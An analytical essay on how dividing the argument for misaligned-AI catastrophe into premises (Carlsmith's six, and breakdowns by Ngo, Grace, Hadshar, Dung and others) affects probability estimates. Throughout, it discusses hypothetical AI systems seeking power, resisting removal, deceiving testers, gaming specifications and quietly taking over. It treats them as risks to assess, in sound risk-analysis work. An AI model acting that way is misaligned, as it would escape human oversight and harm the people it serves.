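# Do estimates of misaligned AI risk depend on how the argument is divided into premises?

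## What are the six premises, and when can redrawing them change the total?

Misaligned AI is artificial intelligence that acts on objectives its designers did not intend. Much of the concern is that a capable misaligned system might seek power, since money, computing resources and influence help with almost any objective. It might also resist attempts to take that power back. If enough systems succeeded, nearly all humans could permanently lose power to AI, which is known as disempowerment. Many researchers would count that as an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

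People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI often divide the argument for it into premises, give each premise a probability and multiply. The set of premises is a breakdown, the points where one premise stops and the next begins are its boundaries, and the product of the probabilities is its total. Published totals range from well under 1% to above 75%. It would be a problem if much of that range came from where people put the boundaries, because the risk is the same wherever they put them.

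### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the risk into six premises about what happens by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

His argument is about what he calls APS systems. The A stands for advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The P stands for agentic planning, meaning that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The S stands for strategic awareness, meaning that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only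 the game.

A system is "practically PS-misaligned", where PS is short for power-seeking, if its objectives would lead it to seek power in unintended ways on at least one input that it would actually meet once deployed. Carlsmith reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. A program running an electrical grid that plans to supply town A and leave town B dark is misaligned, and possibly very harmful, but it poses no threat to humanity's whole future. The worrying version of the grid program seeks power, by hacking into extra computers to help with its plan or by resisting when people try to remove it from the grid. A system can fall short of full PS-alignment without being practically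 PS-misaligned, because full PS-alignment requires good behaviour on every input compatible with physics.

A credence is a person's subjective probability for a claim. These are Carlsmith's original ones, with the product so far in the last column.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
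| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than to build practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, say causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
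| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

So the total is about 5%, though Carlsmith raised it to above 10% a year later.

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion, and he invites readers with other forecasts to use their own number. Premise 2 uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and flammable ones are the cheapest to make, Carlsmith would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Premise 2 can therefore hold because planning and strategic awareness are useful, which he thinks is the main reason, or because the available training methods tend to produce them anyway. He leaves a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, mostly to cover futures in which collections of specialised systems do the work without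 adding up to an APS system.

He finds premise 3 harder to assess. He expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult with anything like current machine learning, where developers select systems that perform well on some measure of behaviour but do not directly control their internal objectives. Practical PS-alignment might still be manageable, because developers can limit what a system can do and what situations it meets, and ordinary testing should expose many problems before deployment unless the system deceives its testers. For premise 4, he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and he thinks nearly everyone has reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He weighs this against competition between developers, their uneven caution and the poor prospects for international coordination. He gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane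 Katrina, and damage on that scale is far short of ending human control. He admits he has not thought very much about premise 6.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power, and that the leading defences of the claim do not establish it. A reader who agrees with Thorstad would presumably give premise 3 or premise 4 a lower probability. That change would reflect a different view of how AI systems behave, so it would lower the total under any sensible division of the argument into premises.

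### Why the boundaries should not matter

Every credence in the table after the first is conditional. The 40% on premise 5 is Carlsmith's probability of disempowerment if premises 1 to 4 are true, so that AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Without those assumptions, his probability of disempowerment is 5.4%.

Conditional credences are what make it legitimate to multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual link between the two kinds of credence, the Ratio Formula: one's credence in X given E equals one's credence in X and E together, divided by one's credence in E (which must not be zero). Multiplying both sides by the credence in E gives

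P(E and X) = P(E) × P(X | E)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule for two claims. Applying it again gives the rule for three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The same step extends it to six claims or sixty. Nothing here requires the claims to be independent of one another. To see why the steps in the middle leave no trace on the answer, write each conditional probability as a ratio:

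P(A) × [P(A and B) / P(A)] × [P(A and B and C) / P(A and B)]

Everything cancels except P(A and B and C).

If the premises of two breakdowns jointly describe the same event, the conditional credences in each multiply to the forecaster's probability for that event, so the totals are equal. Merging Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 into a single premise at 26% (65% × 40%), splitting premise 3 into five smaller claims, or reordering the premises leaves the total at 5.1%, as long as the conditional credences change to match.

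This holds for a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose credences obey the rules of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherence requires credences that fit together perfectly and, on the usual reading, complete confidence in every logical truth, which no actual human manages. The invariance result is therefore a standard for judging forecasters, and whether real forecasters meet it is an empirical question.

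### Moving the trillion-dollar line

The damage threshold in premise 4 is a good test case because it is plainly arbitrary (Carlsmith introduces the figure with "say"). Suppose a forecaster who shares all of Carlsmith's credences lowers the threshold from $1 trillion to $100 billion, roughly 60% of the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Premise 4 is now easier to satisfy, and the forecaster raises it from 65% to 80%. The extra 15 percentage points stand for worlds in which misaligned systems do somewhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion of damage and get no further. If every route to disempowerment passes through a trillion dollars of damage, none of those extra worlds contains a disempowerment. The probability of disempowerment, given premises 1 to 3, is still 26%, but it now makes up a smaller share of a larger whole:

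- with the line at $1 trillion, 65% × 40% = 26%
- with the line at $100 billion, 80% × 32.5% = 26%

The probability of premise 5 has to fall from 40% to 32.5%. It is conditional on premise 4, which now describes a milder disaster, and milder disasters less often end in the loss of everything.

A forecaster who raises premise 4 to 80% after the rewording but forgets to lower premise 5 gets 80% × 40% = 32% for the chance of disempowerment if premises 1 to 3 are true. The old breakdown gave 26%. The overall total rises from 5.1% to 6.3%, though only the wording has changed. One traditional way to show the mistake is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together guarantee a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and so willingly pays $75 and $30 for two tickets, exactly one of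 which will pay $100. The careless forecaster would accept a similar pair of bets once premises 1 to 3 have come true. Going by the new breakdown, the forecaster will pay $32 for a ticket that pays $100 if disempowerment follows. Going by the old one, the forecaster gives a 74% chance that it won't, and will pay $74 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $106 and return $100 whatever happens.

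The condition about every route passing through the line matters, and it could fail. Carlsmith's own list of ways in which an AI system might seek power includes manipulating politics and making people more reliant on it, and one can imagine a takeover by such means that breaks very little until it is complete. Suppose the forecaster gives disempowerment 28% in all, given premises 1 to 3, with 2 of those points on quiet takeovers that do less than a trillion dollars of damage first. The original breakdown leaves both points out. If half of the quiet takeovers cross the $100 billion line, lowering the line brings in one more point, the product of premises 4 and 5 becomes 27%, and the total rises to 5.3%. This forecaster has made no mistake. The two sets of premises describe slightly different events, and the second event is a little more likely. (Someone might reply that losing control of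 the world is itself more than a trillion dollars of damage. On that reading the condition holds automatically, which mostly goes to show how much hangs on the word "damage".)

The product is the probability that all six premises come true, but catastrophe might also happen without all of them. Carlsmith mentions systems that people build out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, and systems that seek power without qualifying as APS. He therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't strictly fit the premises.

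Comparing breakdowns premise by premise can also mislead. If the forecaster's beliefs are held fixed and every disempowerment crosses the line, premise 5 can range from 26%, when the line is so low that premise 4 is certain, to nearly 100%, when the line is so high that only worlds headed for disempowerment cross it. An author who puts premise 5 at 30% and another who puts it at 60% may agree completely, so it is better to compare their totals.

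### Where a difference between two totals can come from

Suppose one author's total is 5% and another's is 50%. If both authors had coherent probabilities, meant the same event, and held the same beliefs, their totals would be equal. So at least one of those conditions fails, and how to interpret the gap depends on which.

Estimates may differ because they have different target events, meaning the exact outcome, by an exact date, whose probability the total is meant to be. A small change to the target event can change the total even if the underlying beliefs stay the same. Carlsmith's credences give 5.1% for existential catastrophe by 2070 and 5.4% for disempowerment by 2070. For catastrophe given that APS systems become feasible by then, premise 1 drops out and the same credences give 7.9%. A later deadline would also raise the figure. Carlsmith leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers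 the wrong people and those in which misaligned systems do irreparable harm without seeking power, so a total that includes them covers a broader target event.

An author's judgement may also change with how the argument is divided, which is a form of incoherence. Psychologists have good evidence that this can happen. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, some participants gave the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others gave the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, Sunday is hottest or it isn't, and pulls answers towards one half, while the second suggests seven days and pulls them towards one seventh. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the original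 studies with 603 American participants. They found the effect again in most of the scenarios, though weaker than before, and found no consistent support for it in two. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports a related bias in professional risk analysis, where people's probabilities lean towards an even spread over whichever events the analyst has listed.

These experiments divide a question into rival possibilities, only one of which will come true, whereas an AI risk breakdown divides a story into successive steps that must all come true. The evidence makes it plausible that the division affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much, or even in which direction, for a chain of six conditional premises. Critics of long chains worry that they lead to underestimates, because people who multiply many premises tend to rate each one too low (the multiple-stage fallacy).

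Finally, the forecasters may simply disagree. Coherence does very little to prevent this, because it governs how one person's credences fit together, and many coherent sets of credences are possible on the same evidence. Two coherent forecasters can therefore give estimates of 1% and 80%. They might disagree about facts, such as how well testing exposes deception, or about values. Values affect Carlsmith's breakdown most visibly at premise 6, since whether a future run by AI systems would be a catastrophe depends partly on what one thinks makes a future good.

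In interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found this by using a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from the interviews, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are an unrepresentative sample, and few people lay out their whole reasoning in an interview. Still, the pattern suggests examining beliefs about how AI development will go before examining values.

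Carlsmith lets readers substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe. Two readers who do so and then give premise 6 different credences may disagree about values, or they may have chosen different target events, and there may not always be a fact of the matter about which. Carlsmith thinks the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the individual premises, which is one reason to compare estimates of that probability instead.

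Some differences are also too small to interpret. Putting low-end and high-end numbers into all the premises takes the total from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith also reports that his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations are most salient to him. A gap between a 4% total and an 8% total falls within that second range, so it needs no explanation.

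### Published breakdowns as a natural experiment

The direct way to measure how premise boundaries affect the total would be to randomly assign different breakdowns to similar people and compare their totals. The existing literature instead contains breakdowns that various authors published for their own reasons. One can try to treat these as a natural experiment, but they are weaker evidence.

The idea is familiar in public health. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure to something. For example, Scotland set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol in 2018 while England had none, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions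 in the two countries before and after the change. The comparison is informative as long as the groups are otherwise similar. If Scotland had also closed half of its pubs that year, researchers could not have told how much of any change was due to the price.

Published breakdowns nearly always differ in more than how they divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is a mild case, because it follows Carlsmith closely and includes a table matching its claims to his premises. But it replaces "by 2070" with "the not-too-distant future", which changes the target event. Its claim about power-seeking omits the trillion-dollar threshold, which moves the boundary of that premise. It also replaces Carlsmith's strategic awareness with a requirement that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. It was written two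 years later by someone else, with different beliefs. If a reader put numbers on both lists and got different totals, they couldn't tell from the comparison alone which of these changes was responsible.

Authors' beliefs about the risk also influence where they draw the boundaries between premises. Carlsmith says that his premises represent his key uncertainties in chunks that feel about right to him. An author who thinks that humanity's best chance lies in reacting to early disasters will naturally give that stage its own premise, while one who expects the first serious failure to leave no chance to recover will see no point in doing so. Their totals would differ too, but the boundaries need not have caused any of that difference. If long breakdowns come with low totals across the literature, this may be because some authors who thought the risk was lower listed more of the things that must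 go wrong first, rather than because length lowers the total.

The cleanest evidence therefore comes from comparing one forecaster's totals for the same risk under two breakdowns. Craig and colleagues draw a similar contrast between study designs. If researchers survey different people before and after a change, differences between the people can bias the result; measuring the same people twice removes that problem. Likewise, a single forecaster brings the same knowledge, values and general pessimism to both breakdowns. If the target event is also the same, and the forecaster has learned nothing relevant in between, then differences in beliefs or events can't explain a gap between the totals, and a gap larger than the normal variation in their answers suggests incoherence. The size of the gap also gives a rough idea of how much redrawing the premises can change the total. If redrawing them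 moves individual forecasters from 5% to 7%, it is unlikely to explain much of the spread in published estimates, which run from under 1% to above 75%.

One weakness of measuring the same people twice is the lack of a control group. A forecaster may notice a consideration in the second breakdown that the first one hid, and so have a good reason to change the total. But a forecaster who remembers the first total can also steer the second towards it, as Carlsmith openly did when he restated his argument in fewer premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. Two matching totals are stronger evidence when the forecaster reached the second without looking back at the first.

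## How do other published arguments divide the same risk?

Several works, including Carlsmith's report, set out premises for roughly the same story, in which people build very capable AI systems, the systems pursue goals nobody intended and gain power over humans, and the future goes badly. Other authors have divided this story into between one and nine claims, and they disagree about which parts need an argument.

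### Agency as a separate premise

Carlsmith includes agency in his definition of an APS system, so his argument has no separate premise about whether advanced AI will have goals and plans. Premise 1, on whether such systems are feasible, covers part of that question, and premise 2, on whether there are strong incentives to build them, covers another part. Three other authors give the question its own premise.

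Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, defends a "second species" argument, which Carlsmith thought the closest existing analysis to his own. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) Humans control the world because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If they build far more intelligent AIs that don't want to obey them, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo thinks there is a significant chance that four claims come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

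1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. The goals will be misaligned, in that they aim at outcomes humans would find undesirable and conflict with human goals.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident in claim 1, then 4, then 3, and least confident in claim 2, which concerns agency, in each case assuming the earlier claims. He concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too heavily on analogies with humans. Carlsmith's order is different. Ngo's claim 4 roughly covers Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5, which have a joint probability of 26%, lower than the 40% on premise 3. This could mean that Carlsmith has more faith in humanity's ability to stop misaligned AI, but the two authors are also considering different systems. The last premise is easier to believe when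 the first requires more capable AI, and Ngo's claim 1 requires AI much more intelligent than humans, whereas an APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts states the argument in order to list its gaps. She supposes that people build superhuman AI, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Premise I is that any such system is likely to be goal-directed. Premise II is that the outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Premise III is that if most of them have such bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will either destroy humanity quickly or gradually accumulate power.

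Premise I is demanding, because a wide range of goals is dangerous only if a system pursues them with something close to consistent maximisation, taking any effective opportunity, however strange. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would tidy the house without looking for new ways to do so or trying to make itself more consistent. A future full of such machines would make premise I false. In Carlsmith's breakdown, it would count against premise 2, because he allows there that systems which don't really plan may do most of the useful work.

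*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, by Rose Hadshar, also of AI Impacts, divides the risk most finely. Its "preconditions" stage contains four claims, about timing, capability, goal-directedness and situational awareness. The last replaces Carlsmith's strategic awareness. Hadshar then divides misalignment into two routes. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from what they wanted. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and the agent went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. For example, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner learned to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.

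Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation appear in the same list as the successive steps, but they are alternative routes to misalignment, and only one of them needs to happen. A longer list of claims therefore doesn't always mean that more of them must be true. Someone who gives 30% to the first and 20% to the second should put the probability of misalignment between 30% and 50%, depending on how much they overlap. Multiplying them would give 6%, which is the probability of both happening if they are independent.

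The row for incentives is blank in the appendix that matches Hadshar's claims to Carlsmith's premises, but little is missing. Carlsmith's premise 1 is only that people *could* build APS systems, so he needs a further premise to conclude that they will. Hadshar's preconditions are that the relevant systems *will* exist. Anyone who doubts that people will have reason to build them should already have given the preconditions a lower probability, and adding an incentives premise would count that doubt twice.

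### From possible to built

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes the step from possible to built explicit. His 2024 argument for near-term disempowerment concerns AI that could permanently disempower humanity, whether by causing extinction or by leaving humans alive without control of their future. It has five premises, all with a deadline of 2100:

1. Humanity will be capable of building such AI.
2. If humanity is capable of building it, someone will.
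3. If someone builds it, someone will build a misaligned version.
4. If someone builds a misaligned version, some misaligned version will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung's second and third premises are both stronger than Carlsmith's. In the second, Carlsmith asks whether there are strong incentives, while Dung asks whether people will act on them. Dung expects they will, because coordinating to refrain would be hard. In the third, Carlsmith claims that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, while Dung claims that someone will build an unsafe one.

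Dung describes only four of his five premises as substantive. The fifth follows almost by definition, because he counts an AI system as capable of disempowering humanity only if an attempt would succeed. Doubts about whether humans could fight back therefore belong under his first two premises, on whether anyone can and will build a system that strong. Carlsmith gives his own fifth premise 40%, but a reader who shares all his beliefs should still give Dung's fifth premise close to 100%. Dung's argument ends with disempowerment, so it has no counterpart to Carlsmith's premise 6, on whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

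Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine nearly all the premises into a single conditional, the title of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superhuman AI made with anything like current methods, and the claim doesn't cover whether anyone will build it. The book does argue for intermediate steps, including that developers can't choose what a trained system will end up wanting and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. But a reader who gives the conditional a probability of 10% could think that alignment will probably work, that misaligned systems will mostly have no reason to take over, or that people will stop them, and the 10% doesn't show which.

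### Partial and reordered arguments

Several recent works contain only part of the argument or change its order. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma in which misaligned AGI and aligned AGI each carry a serious risk of catastrophe. Its claim about misalignment is that if AGI arises and is misaligned, a takeover catastrophe is likely. This assumes Carlsmith's first three premises and merges the fourth and fifth. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, anyone who rejects the conditional needs to say that misaligned AGI is unlikely to seek power excessively and so try to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's breakdown also allows the reply that such systems might well try but humans might stop them. That reply is easier to overlook when the two premises are merged.

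The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) put takeover before misalignment in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study transformative AI, which performs every economically valuable task better than humans, and they expect it to take over key decisions for two reasons. It may seek power, and competition will push people to hand decisions over voluntarily, because firms that keep slow human decision-makers will lose to firms that don't. They then ask whether the AI's goals are compatible with long-run human flourishing. If they are, the result can be extraordinary abundance. AI that won't accept correction is a second path to disaster.

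Like any reordering, this doesn't change a coherent forecaster's total, provided that "takeover" means the same thing in both orders. Growiec and Prettner include a voluntary handover, whereas Carlsmith's premise 5 covers only disempowerment that results from misaligned power-seeking. If people gave control of the economy to an AI system that had never sought power, and its goals turned out to be bad for humans, that future would follow Growiec and Prettner's path to disaster without satisfying Carlsmith's premises.

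*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with another kind of missing path. Let C be a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and let E be any of three permanent existential outcomes. The probability of E is then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The first term equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three outcomes given the catastrophe. The second covers existential outcomes that occur without the catastrophe, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires anyone who omits the second term to assume explicitly that it is zero. The quiet takeovers discussed earlier, which Carlsmith's product leaves out, are also existential outcomes that occur without the catastrophe.

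Carlsmith's premise 5 may also skip a step. Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that much of the discussion tries to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, which is not enough to show that humans would be disempowered. Grace similarly thinks the argument seems to treat control as zero-sum when it isn't. Carlsmith's premise goes straight from AI systems seeking more and more power to nearly all humans permanently losing theirs, so a reader who doubts that step has to account for that doubt in their estimate for premise 5.

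Some arguments have no premise about goals. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a second species argument with different premises from Ngo's: humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to humans', and so AI will dominate humans. It lists an argument from "competent non-aligned agents" separately. AI Impacts cautions that some of the ten arguments describe the same causal path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. A reader who finds each of these two arguments 5% likely to be right therefore shouldn't add them to get 10%, because the risk is still 5% if they describe the same futures.

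### The arguments set against Carlsmith's premises

The table shows which parts of each argument correspond to Carlsmith's six premises. "Assumed" means that the argument takes the premise as given and assigns it no probability. The pairings are approximate because almost no two of these premises are worded the same way.

| Argument | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. High-impact power-seeking | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Main changes |
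|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Claims 1 and 2 | Claims 1 and 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 4 | Not a separate claim | Splits off agency; merges 4 and 5 |
| Grace | Assumed, except agency (I) | A reason for I | II | III | III | II | Splits off agency; merges 4 and 5; moves 6 into the premise about goals |
| Hadshar | Preconditions | Blank | Misalignment | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Splits 1 and 3; drops 2 as a separate premise |
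| Dung | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Mostly premises 1 and 2 | Dropped | Replaces incentives with actual building; moves most of 5 to the start |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Assumed | Assumed | The conditional | The conditional | The conditional | The conditional | Merges 3 to 6 |
| *Misalignment or misuse?* | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | The conditional | The conditional | The conditional | Merges 4 to 6 |
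| Growiec and Prettner | Arrival of transformative AI | A reason for takeover | Misalignment | Takeover | Takeover | Misalignment | Puts takeover first; adds voluntary handover and a path through uncorrectable AI |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Part of C | Part of C | Part of C | C | E, given C | E, given C | Merges 1 to 4; adds E without C |

Other authors merge premise 2 into another premise, or assume it, more often than any other premise. Carlsmith gives it 80%, so leaving it out would raise his total from 5.1% to 6.4% if nothing else changed. But something else should change, because an author who drops the premise has usually either moved its content into a claim that capable systems will exist or assumed that they do, and in the second case the estimate is for a different event.

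### Where bad goals end and harmful action begins

Most of these arguments have one premise about AI systems' goals and another about what the systems do. The boundary between the two premises is in very different places in different arguments, even though it looks natural.

Carlsmith hypothesizes that an APS system which pursues problematic objectives through strategically aware planning will by default also seek power in unintended ways. This hypothesis, which he calls instrumental convergence, supports premise 3, because practical PS-misalignment already involves power-seeking. Premise 4 then covers whether anyone deploys such systems, whether they meet inputs that trigger the power-seeking, and whether the damage is large enough. Hadshar's breakdown puts the inference from unintended goals to power-seeking a stage later. Misalignment there requires only that a system's goals diverge from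 human ones, and Hadshar treats the claim that misaligned systems will seek power as separate. The appendix pairs that claim with Carlsmith's premise 4, while noting that the two lists are not identical.

The program that runs an electrical grid and leaves town B dark has an unintended goal but never seeks power. If every advanced system turned out like that, Hadshar's misalignment claim would be true and the power-seeking claim false. Dung's third premise could likewise be true and his fourth false. Carlsmith's premise 3 would already have failed, because the program is practically PS-aligned. Grace's premise II would fail too, but because a region without electricity is not nearly as bad as an empty universe.

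Grace places two objections under different premises, although both explain why an AI system with unintended goals might leave humans in charge. The first, under premise II (whether the goals are bad), is that AI systems may have only short-term goals. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the time accumulating resources for better chess. The second, under premise III (whether the systems would overpower humanity), is that taking over the world may be too difficult to be worthwhile, even if it would help a system achieve its goals. An AI system trying to maximise Amazon's market share, for example, might sell people far too much and never find that killing everyone was its best strategy.

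The next table lists these two possibilities and two others. For each, it shows which premise would be false if all highly capable systems fit that description.

| How the systems turn out | Carlsmith | Ngo | Grace | Hadshar | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their goals are unintended but short-term | 3 or 4 | 2 | II | Goal-directedness | 4 |
| Their goals are long-term, but takeover isn't worth the cost | 3 or 4 | 4 | III | Power-seeking | 4 |
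| They try to take over and humans stop them | 4 or 5 | 4 | III | Disempowerment | 1 or 2 |
| They take over, but their values are close enough to human ones to produce a good future | 6 | 3 | II | Existential catastrophe | None |

Some of these placements depend on details. Carlsmith mentions limited time horizons under both premise 3 and premise 4, because a system with short-term goals might seek no power, or seek a little and do limited damage. Successful human resistance counts against his premise 4 if it comes before a trillion dollars of damage and against premise 5 if it comes after. In Dung's breakdown, a failed attempt shows that the AI system wasn't capable of disempowering humanity in his sense. For Yudkowsky and Soares, all four possibilities count against the same conditional.

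The last row depends on what "bad goals" means. Grace doubts that a small difference between an AI system's values and human values would be disastrous. She argues that humans' values also differ from one another's, and that machine learning already produces realistic faces without anyone having listed everything a face needs. If she is right, a system might take control and use it roughly as a decent human would, and its goals would then count as acceptable under her premise II. Carlsmith considers this possibility only at premise 6, where he lists the partial alignment of the systems in charge as a possible reason for optimism. It doesn't affect Dung's argument, because humans would have lost control however good the result.

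Some invented numbers show how much these placements matter. Take 100 equally likely futures in which highly capable AI exists, and suppose that a forecaster sorts them as follows:

- in 40, the systems have the goals their designers intended
- in 20, they have unintended goals, but only short-term ones
- in 20, they have unintended long-term goals, but takeover isn't worth the cost
- in 10, they try to take over and fail
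- in 10, they succeed

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a successful takeover at 10%. The probability they give to the systems having bad goals depends on which goals count as bad. If every unintended goal counts, as it does for Dung, the probability is 60%, and about 17% of those futures end in takeover. If short-term goals don't count, as for Grace, it is 40%, and 25% of those futures end in takeover. If only goals that lead to unintended power-seeking count, which is closer to Carlsmith's definition, it is 20%, and half of those futures end in takeover. Two forecasters who put the probability of misalignment at 20% and 60% could therefore have exactly the same beliefs, though the first would sound more optimistic about alignment and more pessimistic about human resistance.

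### Which arguments come with probabilities

Of these authors, only Carlsmith assigns a probability to every premise. Dung asks readers to supply their own probabilities, and because his argument is deductively valid, his conclusion is at least as probable as all his premises being true together. Hadshar grades the evidence for each claim and calls the evidence overall "concerning but inconclusive". Growiec and Prettner assign symbols to the branches of their argument, and they argue that society should spend far more on AI safety even if catastrophe is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of their conditional as a whole, but they don't assign a probability to each premise.

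Verbal descriptions and rankings of the premises barely constrain the total probability. In a wiki version of Grace's argument, AI Impacts gives each of the three premises a "substantial" probability and the conclusion a "non-negligible" one. If each premise had a probability of 30%, the total would be about 3%, while at 80% each it would be about 51%. Ngo's ranking narrows the range only slightly. If his credence in claim 2, his least certain, were 50%, the total could be anywhere from just above 6% to just below 50%.

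Most of the published breakdowns give no total, so comparing them is a much weaker test of whether breakdowns with more premises, or with a later boundary between goals and action, have lower totals. They are still useful as alternative sets of questions to put to the same forecaster, but the people who answer the questions have to supply the numbers.

The authors also didn't work independently. Carlsmith thanks Ngo, Grace, Soares and Yudkowsky for input on earlier stages of his report. Dung names the report as a particular influence, and Hadshar uses its definition of power-seeking. The breakdowns are more like edited versions of one another than separate attempts at the problem, so their similarity is weak evidence that they contain the right steps.

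Grace, Yudkowsky and Soares all assume that people build superhuman AI, so differences over premises 1 and 2 can't explain much of why they disagree about the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain. Grace considers existential risk a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Her reasons are mostly factual: how closely trained systems will match human values, how large an advantage intelligence brings, and how much of the world's thinking AI systems will do before people have learned to manage them. That suggests a real disagreement about AI, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Grace reached her view while listing gaps in the argument, and a long list of ways for an argument to fail may itself make the conclusion seem less likely.

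## Does splitting a claim into more steps distort the estimate?

Carlsmith's six premises imply a probability of about 5%. Some critics think that splitting almost any claim into six premises would produce a low estimate, because people rarely give each premise a high enough probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Nate Soares has applied it to Carlsmith's report. The number of premises wouldn't change a coherent forecaster's estimate, so the criticism is about how real people estimate probabilities. Psychologists have run many experiments on that, but hardly any concern AI.

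### The case against long chains

Yudkowsky's main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention, and thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each. (Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.) By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

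Trump's nomination doesn't by itself make 2% a bad forecast, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance, but objects to his estimates for the last two stages. If Trump had already survived four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had believed in August, and his chance of surviving each of the other two should have been well above 50%. Silver knew that he had to multiply conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that people who only imagine a surprising event change their minds much less than people who see it happen.

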